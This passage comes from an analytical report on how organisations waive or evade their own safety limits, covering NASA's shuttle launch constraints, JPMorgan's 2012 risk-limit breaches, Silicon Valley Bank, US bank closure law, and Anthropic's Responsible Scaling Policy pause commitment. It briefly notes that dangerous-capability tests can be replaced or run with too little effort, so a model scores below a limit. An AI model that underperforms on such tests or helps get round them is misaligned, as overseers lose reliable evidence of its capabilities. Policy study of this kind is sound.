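Sources disagree about whether the launch broke any temperature limit. Thomas's testimony implies that the criteria contained a figure of 31°F. The Space Review's *Weather and launch failures* argues that 31°F and 40°F were design requirements, which NASA never applied as launch limits. The air was at 36°F at launch, so a 31°F limit on air temperature would not have stopped the flight. Thiokol later calculated that the failed joint, chilled by the fuel tank, was at about 16°F. NASA has since written such limits down. KEDT (2026) reports that one criterion for the Moon mission Artemis II ruled out a launch if the air at two specified heights stayed above 94.5°F for 30 minutes.

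A written criterion can also fail. In March 1987, an Atlas-Centaur rocket took off through storm clouds although the rules barred launches near lightning. Lightning struck the rocket and changed one word in its guidance software, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The weather officer was supposed to state whether conditions met the criteria, but The Space Review recounts that he told the launch team he was "go if you are". Launch teams habitually collected weather data only until they got an acceptable reading.

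### Columbia: foam loss without a constraint

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA originally required that the tank not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. The heat shield therefore had to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle did not meet the debris requirements on any mission. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles.

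The "In-Flight Anomaly" label was the closest thing to a launch constraint. Once managers gave a problem this label, a named part of NASA had to resolve it before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. In June 1983, NASA used the label after a large piece of foam came off the "bipod ramp", near the struts joining the shuttle to the tank. But it closed the anomaly after repairing the shuttle's tiles, without correcting the cause of the foam loss. In 1992, NASA for the first time launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still open.

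Later that year, after the ramp lost foam again, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said that foam was not a safety issue. Managers were still relying on the first office's hazard report ten years later. NASA had no procedure for updating a hazard analysis when new anomalies occurred, so the acceptance, like the O-ring waiver, stayed in place as the evidence changed.

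On 7 October 2002, on flight STS-112, a piece of ramp foam about 12 inches long gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photographic analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers led by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, refused. It was the first time they had done so for a known loss of foam from the ramp. Instead, they assigned the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause by 5 December. The next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch before then, on 10 November, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. The action did not block any launches. Managers did not discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and programme rules did not require them to.

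The managers discussed the foam on 31 October, before STS-113. The tank project argued that foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had built the ramp and, incorrectly, that its design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would keep its foam, but its sample left out three known losses. The Board later found that the ramp lost foam on about one flight in ten. The managers approved the flight and agreed to call the foam an accepted risk.

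When foam hit Columbia, managers treated the strike as a maintenance matter and declined to request images of the damage from orbit. In 1988, after debris struck another shuttle, mission control told the crew to inspect the shuttle at once. It had lost a tile, and its commander thought that a thick aluminium plate behind the gap may have been all that prevented a burn-through.

The space station gave managers a strong reason to avoid delay. NASA had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule, and it had promised to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. By late summer 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. If STS-113 had slipped past early December, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2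 date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed the workforce, who described plenty of it.

### Normalization of deviance and its rivals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision, coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. At first a breach alarms people, but they analyse it, find a reason to continue, and the flight lands safely. They then treat the safe landing as evidence that the breach is tolerable, so they accept the next breach of the same size without a new argument, and a slightly larger one by extending the old argument a little. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared relying on past safe flights in this way to playing Russian roulette.

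Past safe flights are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Suppose foam had a 1% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight. The chance of 112 flights in a row without such a loss would be 0.99¹¹², or about 32%. The record that managers cited in October 2002 was therefore consistent with a risk they would never have accepted openly. With the same 1% risk per flight, the chance of no loss in the 24 flights before the Challenger accident would be about 79%.

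A rival explanation is pressure to fly. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer". Feynman connected the two explanations, observing that when engineers can't keep up with a launch schedule, organisations change the criteria so they can still certify flights in time.

Another explanation is that NASA and Thiokol analyzed the data badly. On the eve of the launch, they compared temperatures only for the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. These counts cover only the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger. If the nozzle joints are included, the Commission's table shows damage or heating on ten of the twenty warmer flights, so the contrast is weaker. A better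 chart would have strengthened the engineers' case without settling it, and only the people on the call would have seen it.

Normalization best explains the slow drift. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with continuing to fly within past experience, and the limit that Thiokol's engineers proposed shows how far the drift had gone. They chose 53°F because that was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, although that launch had produced the worst leak past a field joint. Schedule pressure better explains sudden departures from practice. NASA had tolerated foam loss for two decades while still labelling losses from the ramp as anomalies, so habit alone does not explain why managers dropped the label in October 2002, but the Node 2 date does.

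### What a rule without waivers would have stopped

If NASA had been unable to waive its limits, the disruption to shuttle flights would have depended heavily on which limit it enforced. The table counts the flights NASA made while each limit was breached.

| Rule with no waiver | Flights it would have held |
|---|---|
| The tank must shed no dangerous debris | All 112 after the first, including Columbia's last |
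| Booster joints must have a reliable backup seal (from March 1983) | 20, including Challenger's last |
| No flight until engineers resolve the O-ring constraint of July 1985 | 7, including Challenger's last |
| No launch with the booster joints below 65°F | 5: four that suffered field-joint damage, and Challenger's last |
| No launch with the booster joints below 53°F | Challenger's last only |
| No flight until engineers fix the cause of the October 2002 foam loss | 2: STS-113 and Columbia's last |

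NASA could not have flown the shuttle under the debris rule without redesigning the tank or the heat shield. When every flight breaches a limit, managers can't use it to tell dangerous flights from ordinary ones, and they will find some way round it. NASA should have either carried out that redesign in 1981 or set a new limit based on the largest impact the heat shield could survive.

Enforcing the 1985 constraint was feasible, but it would have meant a long stop in flights. Thompson wrote in August 1985 that some lasting repairs would take several years, though he also proposed quick measures such as thicker shims to tighten the joints. Waiving the constraint did not avoid a long stop, because the accident grounded the fleet for 32 months.

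The temperature limits would have disrupted the launch schedule far less. The 65°F limit relies on hindsight, since nobody had raised cold as a cause before January 1985. But by the summer of that year Thiokol had the damaged rings and the test results. A launch criterion based on them would have delayed few flights, some perhaps only until the afternoon.

Banning waivers would still have left other ways to remove or avoid a launch constraint. Marshall could have lifted the constraint by arguing that the new leak test had resolved the nozzle problem. The tracking staff removed it with a mistaken entry, and Columbia's managers avoided a constraint by choosing a different label. Making waivers expire would not have been enough, since Mulloy renewed his waiver six times. A stricter rule would also have needed someone other than the managers responsible for the next launch to decide what counts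 as a breach and when it is resolved.

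## JPMorgan in 2012: limit breaches left to management

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives traded by a small team in London. The bank had set limits on the team's risk and checked them daily. It recorded more than 330 breaches of limits and advisory levels between January and the end of April, about four per trading day. From January through March, the team's portfolio tripled in size.

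The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a hearing record that includes the investigators' report and many of the bank's internal documents.

### What a bank does about a breach

A trading limit caps a number that the bank calculates every day, such as the loss a portfolio would suffer if prices moved against it by a set amount. Traders must stay within a hard limit, while crossing an advisory level only obliges managers to review the position.

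The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, lets each bank decide how strict its limits are. In its *Principles for the Management and Supervision of Interest Rate Risk* (2004), the committee asks banks to tell senior managers about a breach without delay and to have a clear policy on what those managers should do. The policy should also specify whether a limit is absolute or can be exceeded for a short time, and in what circumstances.

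According to JPMorgan's March 2012 presentation on market risk limits, a business unit that breached a limit had to "take immediate steps toward reducing its exposure" unless it received a "one-off approval" from all the limit's grantors and grantees. Grantors are the senior managers who set a limit, and grantees are the managers whose business has to stay within it.

On paper this was presumptive escalation, but the grantee is usually the person asking for the exception, so only the grantors' signatures provide a check. The requirement to take "immediate steps" is also much weaker than the 72-hour deadline for repairing a diesel generator at a nuclear plant, because it sets no deadline for the business to get back within the limit.

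### A portfolio that became too big to sell

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits the bank had not lent out. From 2006 it also traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance on companies' debts. One side pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if a company defaults. JPMorgan called these trades the Synthetic Credit Portfolio and described them as a way to protect the bank in a downturn.

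Such a portfolio is usually measured by its notional amount, the face value of the debt its contracts refer to. The bank's summary of positions shows $4 billion at the start of 2011, $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion on 30 March 2012.

In January 2012, the bank wanted the CIO to reduce the capital that its trades tied up, but the traders estimated that selling even part of the portfolio would already cost about $500 million. They chose to keep their existing trades and sell protection on a huge scale, hoping the new trades would balance the old ones and the premiums would help pay for them. The two sets of trades did not offset each other as planned. Bruno Iksil, the trader whom rivals nicknamed the London Whale, wrote that month that the notional amounts were becoming "scary" and asked what he should do. He had also suggested leaving the portfolio as it was and letting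 it "simply die".

By April, the CIO's position in one American credit index had reached $82.2 billion, which staff calculated was equal to 10 to 15 days of the entire market's trading in it. The CIO could no longer sell quickly without moving prices against itself. Every week that managers let a breach stand therefore made complying with the limit more expensive, and so strengthened the case for another exception.

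### Five measures, all in breach

The CIO used five measures to monitor its trading risk. Several depend on credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a borrower who might default.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Value-at-risk (VaR) | The loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty |
| Credit spread widening 01 (CS01) | The gain or loss if credit spreads widen by 0.01 percentage points |
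| Credit spread widening 10% (CSW10%) | The gain or loss if credit spreads widen by a tenth of their current level |
| Stress loss | The loss in a hypothetical market crisis |
| Stop-loss advisory | Whether losses over a set number of days have passed an advisory level |

The portfolio breached all five risk limits in the first quarter of 2012. Managers ignored some breaches, raised the limit to accommodate others and, for value-at-risk, changed how the bank measured the risk.

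CS01 is the clearest example of a breach that managers ignored. The portfolio was at twice its CS01 limit in January, 3.7 times the limit in early February and more than eleven times the limit in mid-April. The CIO's risk managers considered CS01 a poor guide to this portfolio and discussed replacing it. Their objection was reasonable, because the measure assumes that every spread widens by the same tiny amount, whereas the spreads of risky companies usually move much more than those of safe ones. But it was a reason to agree on a better limit quickly and to stop adding trades until they had one. Instead, the traders kept adding trades while the old limit had no effect and no new one was in place.

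Managers dismissed another warning in the same way. The comprehensive risk measure, which regulators had recently introduced for setting banks' capital, estimates losses over an exceptionally bad year. Early in 2012 it put the portfolio's potential loss at $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The estimate came close to the final loss partly by luck, since the measure describes an extreme case and is not a forecast. But it gave the right order of magnitude when the portfolio had lost less than $200 million.

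### The value-at-risk limit is raised

In mid-January the CIO exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million. Its trades also pushed the bank over its overall limit of $125 million, so the exception needed approval from the bank's most senior executives. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved an increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million until 31 January. The CIO's own limit rose temporarily to $105 million.

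The procedure looks sound, in that senior people outside the CIO made the decision, recorded it, set a new limit and gave it an expiry date. However, according to the request for approval, the CIO expected to have a new VaR model by the end of the month that would cut its measured risk by 44%. The expiry date therefore gave the CIO a deadline for getting the model approved, which it could meet without selling any positions.

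VaR exceeded the temporary limit as well, and by 26 January the CIO was reporting more than $115 million. A staff member estimated that the new method would give about $76 million and expected the bank to adopt it the following Monday, adding, "Limit issues should therefore cease".

### How the new model halved the risk

The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it to the figures for 27 January. For the same portfolio, the CIO's VaR for that day fell from $132 million under the old model to $66 million under the new one, well below even the original limit.

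The CIO had begun work on the new model in 2011, before the breach, believing that the old one overstated the risk, and had submitted it for review that November. The new model recalculated the value of the positions under different market conditions, while the old one relied more on approximation. Banks often replace models for such reasons.

The timing still affected the review. JPMorgan had a separate group to check new models, so the CIO could not approve its own. But one internal email from January contains the advice to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's investigation, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up their work under pressure from the CIO, and said this may have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

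There were serious flaws to overlook. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data by hand from one to the next. After the losses, the bank also discovered a mistake in a formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates:

$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{new}}+r_{\text{old}})}$$

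Instead it divided by their sum:

$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}+r_{\text{old}}}$$

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct formula gives 10/105, or about 9.5%, and the mistaken one gives 10/210, or about 4.8%. Every movement looked half as large as it was, which made the market seem less volatile and lowered the VaR. The task force did not attribute the whole fall in VaR to this mistake, since the new method differed from the old one in other ways.

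On 13 April JPMorgan reported that the CIO's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million. On 10 May it replaced the new model with the old one, corrected the figure to $129 million, and disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the end of March.

A bank should be able to change its risk model during a breach, because the breach may reveal that the model is bad. A safer rule would require the bank to run the old and new models side by side and apply the stricter result until reviewers have backtested the new one by comparing its forecasts with actual losses. This rule would have left the CIO in breach in February, when it was still adding trades. An AI developer that replaces a dangerous-capability test after an AI model has crossed its limit could similarly keep the old result in force until outsiders have checked the new test.

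### Losses that the traders under-reported

A limit can also fail because someone supplies false data. Stop-loss advisories depend on reported losses, and the traders estimated these losses themselves. The credit derivatives they traded had no single closing price, only a range between what buyers offered and what sellers asked. Banks normally value a position near the middle of that range. From early 2012, the CIO's traders increasingly used whichever end made their losses look smaller.

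They kept a spreadsheet of the difference this made. On 16 March, when they calculated the gap at about $300 million, Iksil told a colleague by phone, "I can't keep this going". On 10 April, the first trading day after newspapers wrote about the Whale's trades, the team reported a daily loss of $5.7 million, then revised it to $394.7 million in a second report.

The CIO reported losses of $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. The true losses were larger, and in July the bank had to restate its first-quarter results. The traders' valuations had distorted the loss figures day after day, whereas NASA's tracking staff ended a launch constraint with one mistaken entry. A limit based on the traders' own valuations needed someone independent to check them. The CIO had a valuation control group, but it was understaffed and accepted most of the traders' prices.

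### Prompt notice, and no response

The bank's systems reported the breaches to the CIO's managers and senior risk officers as intended, and Dimon personally approved the higher VaR limit in January. The bank also sent regular risk reports to its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, these reports disclosed at the time both the VaR breach and the new model that halved the VaR figure.

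The OCC did not follow up. It had some excuse, because CIO managers had told its examiners in January that they planned to shrink the portfolio, and the bank had left data on the CIO's performance out of some standard reports. But a shrinking portfolio should not keep breaching its limits by larger and larger amounts, and the reports the OCC did receive were enough to prompt a question. Examiners began asking about the trades only after the newspaper stories of 6 April, and at first they accepted the bank's reassurances.

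No rule required the OCC to act on the notices. Congress has mandated certain sanctions for banks that are short of capital, but JPMorgan had ample capital. Both the bank and the OCC treated the notices as information. After several weeks of daily breach notices, readers learned little from another one, much as NASA had stopped being alarmed by foam loss that occurred on every shuttle flight.

The trading finally stopped after Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, ordered a halt on 23 March. Internal emails show that she wanted no more trades until everyone had discussed a plan for reducing the portfolio. Supporters of discretionary escalation hope managers will step in like this, but Drew's order came more than two months after the January breaches. By then the CIO's positions were so large that stopping new trades did little to limit the damage, and most of the $6.2 billion loss came after the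 end of March.

An automatic stop in January would probably have forced the bank to accept a loss of several hundred million dollars on trades that some managers still expected to recover. A milder rule that, after a breach, blocked only trades that increased the portfolio's size would have cost less. It would have left the bank with roughly the $51 billion portfolio it had at the end of 2011, which could still have lost money but was a third of the size it later reached.

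### The bank's own explanation

JPMorgan Chase mainly blamed its Chief Investment Office (CIO). Its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), presented to investors that July, described the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter as poor and said that scrutiny of the portfolio had not kept pace with its growing complexity.

The task force added in its full report of January 2013 that the CIO's risk department lacked the people and structure to manage the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, and that the review and operation of the new VaR model were inadequate. It also found that the limits were not detailed enough, since they covered the CIO as a whole and none specifically restricted the portfolio's size.

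The last of these points is persuasive. The CIO's risk managers could argue about CS01 and VaR because both depend on modelling choices. They would have found it harder to explain away a breach of a cap on the notional amount, which anyone can add up from the contracts. Notional size is a crude measure of risk because trades can offset one another, but a cap would have flagged how large the portfolio was, which mattered most in this case.

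Poor escalation is a less satisfactory explanation, because senior managers knew about the breaches. They did know less than they should have, since the CIO played down its losses and did not pass on the traders' fears. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the bank routinely disregarded its risk limits. Better reporting from the CIO would not have fixed that, nor would more detailed limits if managers could still raise them or let breaches stand.

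The task force was also not independent. Its head, Michael Cavanagh, was a senior executive of the bank who helped run its corporate and investment banking business. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the report called its views on Dimon consistent with Dimon's own conclusions about himself. The report did say that he could have "better tested his reliance on what he was told", but it gave little weight to his approval of the higher VaR limit.

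In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC ordered JPMorgan Chase to correct its controls. The bank told investors that many of the required changes matched its own recommendations and that it had already made some of them. That September it agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

### Silicon Valley Bank changes an assumption

Ten years later, another American bank, Silicon Valley Bank, also ended a breach by changing the measure. It held large amounts of long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It had a limit on how far a rise in rates could reduce the economic value of its equity, which is the present value of what it owned minus that of what it owed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank had breached its long-term interest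 rate limits on and off since 2017.

In April 2022 the bank began to assume that customers would leave their deposits with it for longer, which reduced its estimated losses from higher interest rates. Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds and $90 of deposits, leaving $10 of equity, and a rise in rates would cut the value of the bonds by $10. Deposits that pay little interest become less of a burden when rates rise, but only while customers leave them there. If the bank expects customers to move their money soon, it might estimate that the deposits' value would fall by only $2, leaving $2 of equity. If it expects them to stay for years, it might estimate a fall of $8, leaving $8 of equity. The new assumption cuts the estimated loss from 80% of equity to 20%, even though the bonds and customers are the same.

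The bank had a consultant's study of its deposits, but the Federal Reserve judged the change poorly supported. The deposits had arrived too recently to show how long they would stay, and rising rates usually encourage customers to move their money sooner. The change made the bank look safer without removing any risk. Supervisors formally criticised its interest rate modelling in November 2022, seven months after the change. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

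## Prompt corrective action: bank sanctions fixed by statute

JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank breached limits they had set for themselves. American banks must also meet legal minimums for capital, and since 1991 a federal statute has specified much of what regulators must do when a bank falls below one. Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold its assets at the values in its accounts and repaid its debts. It absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the statute's system of "prompt corrective action", sanctions get harsher as capital falls, and a bank with almost none left normally faces closure within 90 days.

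### Why Congress limited regulators' discretion

In the 1980s regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations, which mostly lent money for housing, stay open. In 1990 nearly 400 of them reported tangible capital below 3% of assets, and more than 100 of those reported negative capital, according to Benston and Kaufman (1997). The associations that failed had lost more than $100 billion, which bankrupted the government fund that insured their deposits.

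Economists call this leniency forbearance. Deposit insurance makes it possible, because insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money from a failing bank. The insurance also makes forbearance dangerous, because the owners of an insolvent bank have nothing left to lose. They gain if a risky bet pays off, and the insurer covers the loss if it doesn't.

Regulators had their own reasons to delay. Pike and Thomson (1992), in *FDICIA's Prompt Corrective Action Provisions*, recount the economist Edward Kane's argument that regulators are supposed to act for taxpayers but also respond to political pressure and their own interests. Pike and Thomson also cite an estimate that delay added $66 billion to the cost of resolving failed savings and loans. Regulators of ordinary banks were hesitant too. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that they preferred to work informally with troubled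 banks. In about half of 72 sampled cases, this neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the shortfall.

In 1988 the economists George Benston and George Kaufman proposed tying regulators' response to a bank's capital. Congress passed a similar scheme in November 1991. When President Bush signed it into law in December, the fund that insured bank deposits had a deficit of about $7 billion.

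### The five capital categories

Regulators sort banks into five categories using several capital ratios. Tier 1 capital is mainly the owners' equity, and total capital adds items such as some loan-loss reserves. The two risk-based ratios divide Tier 1 capital and total capital, respectively, by the bank's risk-weighted assets, while the leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by unweighted assets. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds in force that year, which had not changed since 1992.

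| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized (must meet all three) | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized (must meet all three) | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized (any one is enough) | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized (any one is enough) | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
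| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank falls into the category set by its worst ratio. A fast-growing bank with risk-based ratios of 9% and 6% but a leverage ratio of 3.5% is therefore undercapitalized. The strongest banks could have a leverage ratio as low as 3% and still count as adequately capitalized if they were not growing quickly.

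The regulators set most of these numbers. Congress limited their choice only for the last category, where the threshold must be between 2% of total assets and 65% of the minimum leverage ratio.

### What the law requires at each step

The text of the statute on govinfo, the US government's document site, mixes duties, defaults and choices.

| Category | Mandatory | Default, unless the regulator finds it would not serve the law's purpose | Discretionary |
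|---|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalized | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days. It may not grow, open branches or enter new businesses except under strict conditions. | None | Any sanction available against a significantly undercapitalized bank |
| Significantly undercapitalized | The regulator imposes at least one sanction from a list. Senior executives get no bonus or pay rise without its written approval. | The bank must sell shares or merge, limit dealings with affiliated companies, and pay no more than the going interest rate on deposits. | Making the bank shrink, dismiss directors or executives, or sell subsidiaries |
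| Critically undercapitalized | Payments on subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debts, stop after 60 days. | The regulator closes the bank within 90 days by appointing a receiver to take it over. | Which alternative to closure to propose |

No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. A bank that fails to produce an acceptable capital plan, or to carry it out, faces the same treatment as a significantly undercapitalized one.

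A regulator that wants to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open must document why that would work better than closing it, and must get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance fund. The exception lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new determination. Each renewal also needs the consent of the FDIC, whose fund would pay for a mistake, whereas NASA's Lawrence Mulloy could renew his launch waivers alone.

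Renewal also gets harder about nine months after the bank became critically undercapitalized, when the regulator looks at its average capital over a calendar quarter. If that average is still below the critical threshold, the bank must close unless it has positive net worth, is following its capital plan, is profitable or has sustainably improving earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. To keep it open, the heads of both agencies must also certify that they do not expect it to fail. If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, generally $50 million since 2014, an inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank.

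The remaining discretion mostly lets regulators be stricter. They can treat a bank as one category lower if they find its condition or practices unsafe, and they can go beyond the statute's requirements. This closely resembles the savings floor in the model of Amador and colleagues.

### Failures and losses in the financial crisis

The law had its first severe test after 2007. GAO followed the 569 banks that fell into one of the three undercapitalized categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. A further 25 banks failed without entering the prompt corrective action process.

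All 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. The median was 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without going through the process. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

This comparison does not measure the law's whole effect, because the 25 banks operated under the same statute and the figures leave out banks that raised capital early to avoid the sanctions. The losses are still troubling, because closing a bank that has equity of 2% should cost the insurer very little if the bank's accounts are accurate. Legal fees and the low prices buyers pay for failed banks explain part of the loss, but the median loss was above a quarter of assets, which suggests that many of these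 banks were worth far less than their accounts showed.

The sanctions also had little time to work. Of the 270 banks, 108 missed the first step and entered the process as significantly or critically undercapitalized. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for no more than two quarters.

### Why capital ratios move late

A bank's capital falls only when it records a loss, which can be long after its borrowers get into trouble. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $6 million of equity, and borrowers stop paying on $10 million of loans. If the bank will eventually recover half, it has lost $5 million. Recording the full loss leaves $1 million of equity against $95 million of assets, or about 1.1%, and the 90-day clock starts. If the managers record a loss of only $2 million, equity is $4 million against $98 million of assets, or about 4.1%. On the leverage ratio,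 the bank is then adequately capitalized and faces none of the sanctions for undercapitalized banks.

Signs of this problem appeared from the start. Applying the proposed thresholds to data from March 1992, Pike and Thomson counted 291 undercapitalized commercial banks, while the FDIC's own list of problem banks had 981. *History of the Eighties*, the proceedings of an FDIC symposium, concluded that closing critically undercapitalized banks early would have saved the FDIC little in that decade. Supervisors had usually restricted troubled banks before the new law would have required it. That conclusion does not contradict the $66 billion estimate, because the estimate concerned savings and loans, which had a different insurer.

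Other indicators worsened earlier in the financial crisis. At the end of 2007, when few banks had yet failed, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that would later fail, compared with 1.0% at similar healthy banks. Regulators also saw problems early: GAO reviewed 252 failures and found that they had put more than four-fifths of the banks on a watch list within the two years before failure, with a median of 631 days' warning.

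Regulators could have used their discretion during those months but often did not. Half of a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Among later failures in the sample, the share was about 22%, so regulators improved. Still, the binding rule took effect too late for many banks, and the officials who had earlier information did not have to act on it.

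### Examiners decide when losses count

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, studied confidential examination records for all US commercial banks from 2000 to 2023. Only 21% of failing banks were critically undercapitalized in the year before failure, and 58% in the final quarter. Counting formal orders, they report that about a quarter of failing banks were subject to prompt corrective action. GAO's figure of 270 out of 295 is higher because it includes every failed bank whose capital had fallen into prompt corrective action's capital categories.

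In the five years before failure, a typical bank's equity fell by about nine percentage points of assets, and about four of those points appeared only through revisions to figures the bank had already reported. Revisions became much more common just after examiners visited, especially federal examiners, who tend to be stricter than state examiners.

The same pattern appears at the 2% closure line. Correia and colleagues looked at banks with low capital that later revised their accounts. Many had originally reported tangible equity just above 2%, and more of the banks fell below that line in the revised accounts. This would be expected if managers were using their latitude over loan values to avoid closure, though it doesn't prove intent in any particular case.

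The statute does little to stop banks from hiding losses. It bars a bank from making material changes to its accounting methods without the FDIC's approval, but only once the bank is critically undercapitalized, and a bank that wants to hide losses has to do so before then.

The 90-day rule therefore moved much of the discretion from closing a bank to valuing its loans. As Correia and colleagues put it, supervision partly produces the "hard information" on which closure depends. AI developers that run their own dangerous-capability tests have similar latitude, since a model may score below a limit because nobody tried hard enough to draw out what it can do.

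### Did mandatory closure shorten the delay?

Defenders of the law argue that it still made regulators close insolvent banks sooner. Regulators told GAO that the law helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The 90-day period also gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. FDIC officials added that banks often held extra capital to stay above the thresholds.

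Some independent evidence supports the claim that the law changed banks' behaviour. Kane, Bennett and Oshinsky (2008), in *Evidence of Improved Monitoring and Insolvency Resolution after FDICIA*, used examination data from 1984 to 2003. They found that after the law a markedly larger share of troubled banks looked for a merger partner instead of staying open until regulators forced them to fail. The difference held in good and bad economic times. But Kane and colleagues note that the law also made examinations more frequent, so the change cannot be attributed entirely to the closure rule.

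The rule probably shortened the time that banks stayed open after *reporting* that their capital was nearly gone. In 1990 more than 100 savings and loans were operating with openly negative capital, which the 1991 law makes very hard to permit for long. The evidence is much weaker for banks that were insolvent but had not yet reported it. In *When time is not on our side*, Cole and White (2017) examined 433 banks closed between 2007 and 2014 and estimated that delay cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the total cost of the failures. By their alternative capital ratios, including one that accounts for bad loans, the banks had fallen below 2% an average of 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them, according to a summary from Florida Atlantic University.

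A natural experiment shows how much the timing depended on examiners. Before the crisis, federal and state examiners took turns at many state-chartered banks, so chance largely determined which banks got a federal examiner in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. In a later presentation of their work, Correia and colleagues (2026) estimated that stricter federal supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, when the average was 3.4%. Banks that failed under stricter supervision closed 432 days sooner, and their cost to the insurance fund, as a share of their assets, was about nine percentage points lower. The cost estimate rests on only 116 failures and is imprecise, and some of the saving may come from closing healthier banks. Stricter supervision also reduced loan growth by about six percentage points between 2008 and 2013, which was a drawback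 for borrowers.

All these banks were subject to the same closure rule, but their closure times differed by more than a year. That gap is much longer than a 90-day deadline, which suggests that better measurement would do more than a shorter deadline.

GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted to modify the system. Rapid loan growth is one candidate. Correia and colleagues found that it predicted failures four to five years ahead better than supervisors' ratings did. But if a growth limit were strict enough to catch a tenth of those failures, about 98% of the banks it flagged would survive. No legislature would close banks on such evidence, but one could reasonably require an early examination of their loans. This would cost far less than closure and make it harder for banks to delay recognizing the losses that trigger the stronger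 sanctions.

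## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote its own rule for pausing, judged whether the rule applied, and could change it with its board's approval. American banks, by contrast, must close when a statute requires it, and they cannot amend the statute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, the company committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in situations that depend on what competitors do.

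### The commitment of 2023

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model reached certain capabilities, Anthropic had to apply the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Before 2026 the company described the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" if its safeguards could not keep the risk acceptable.

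The first version included a narrow exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

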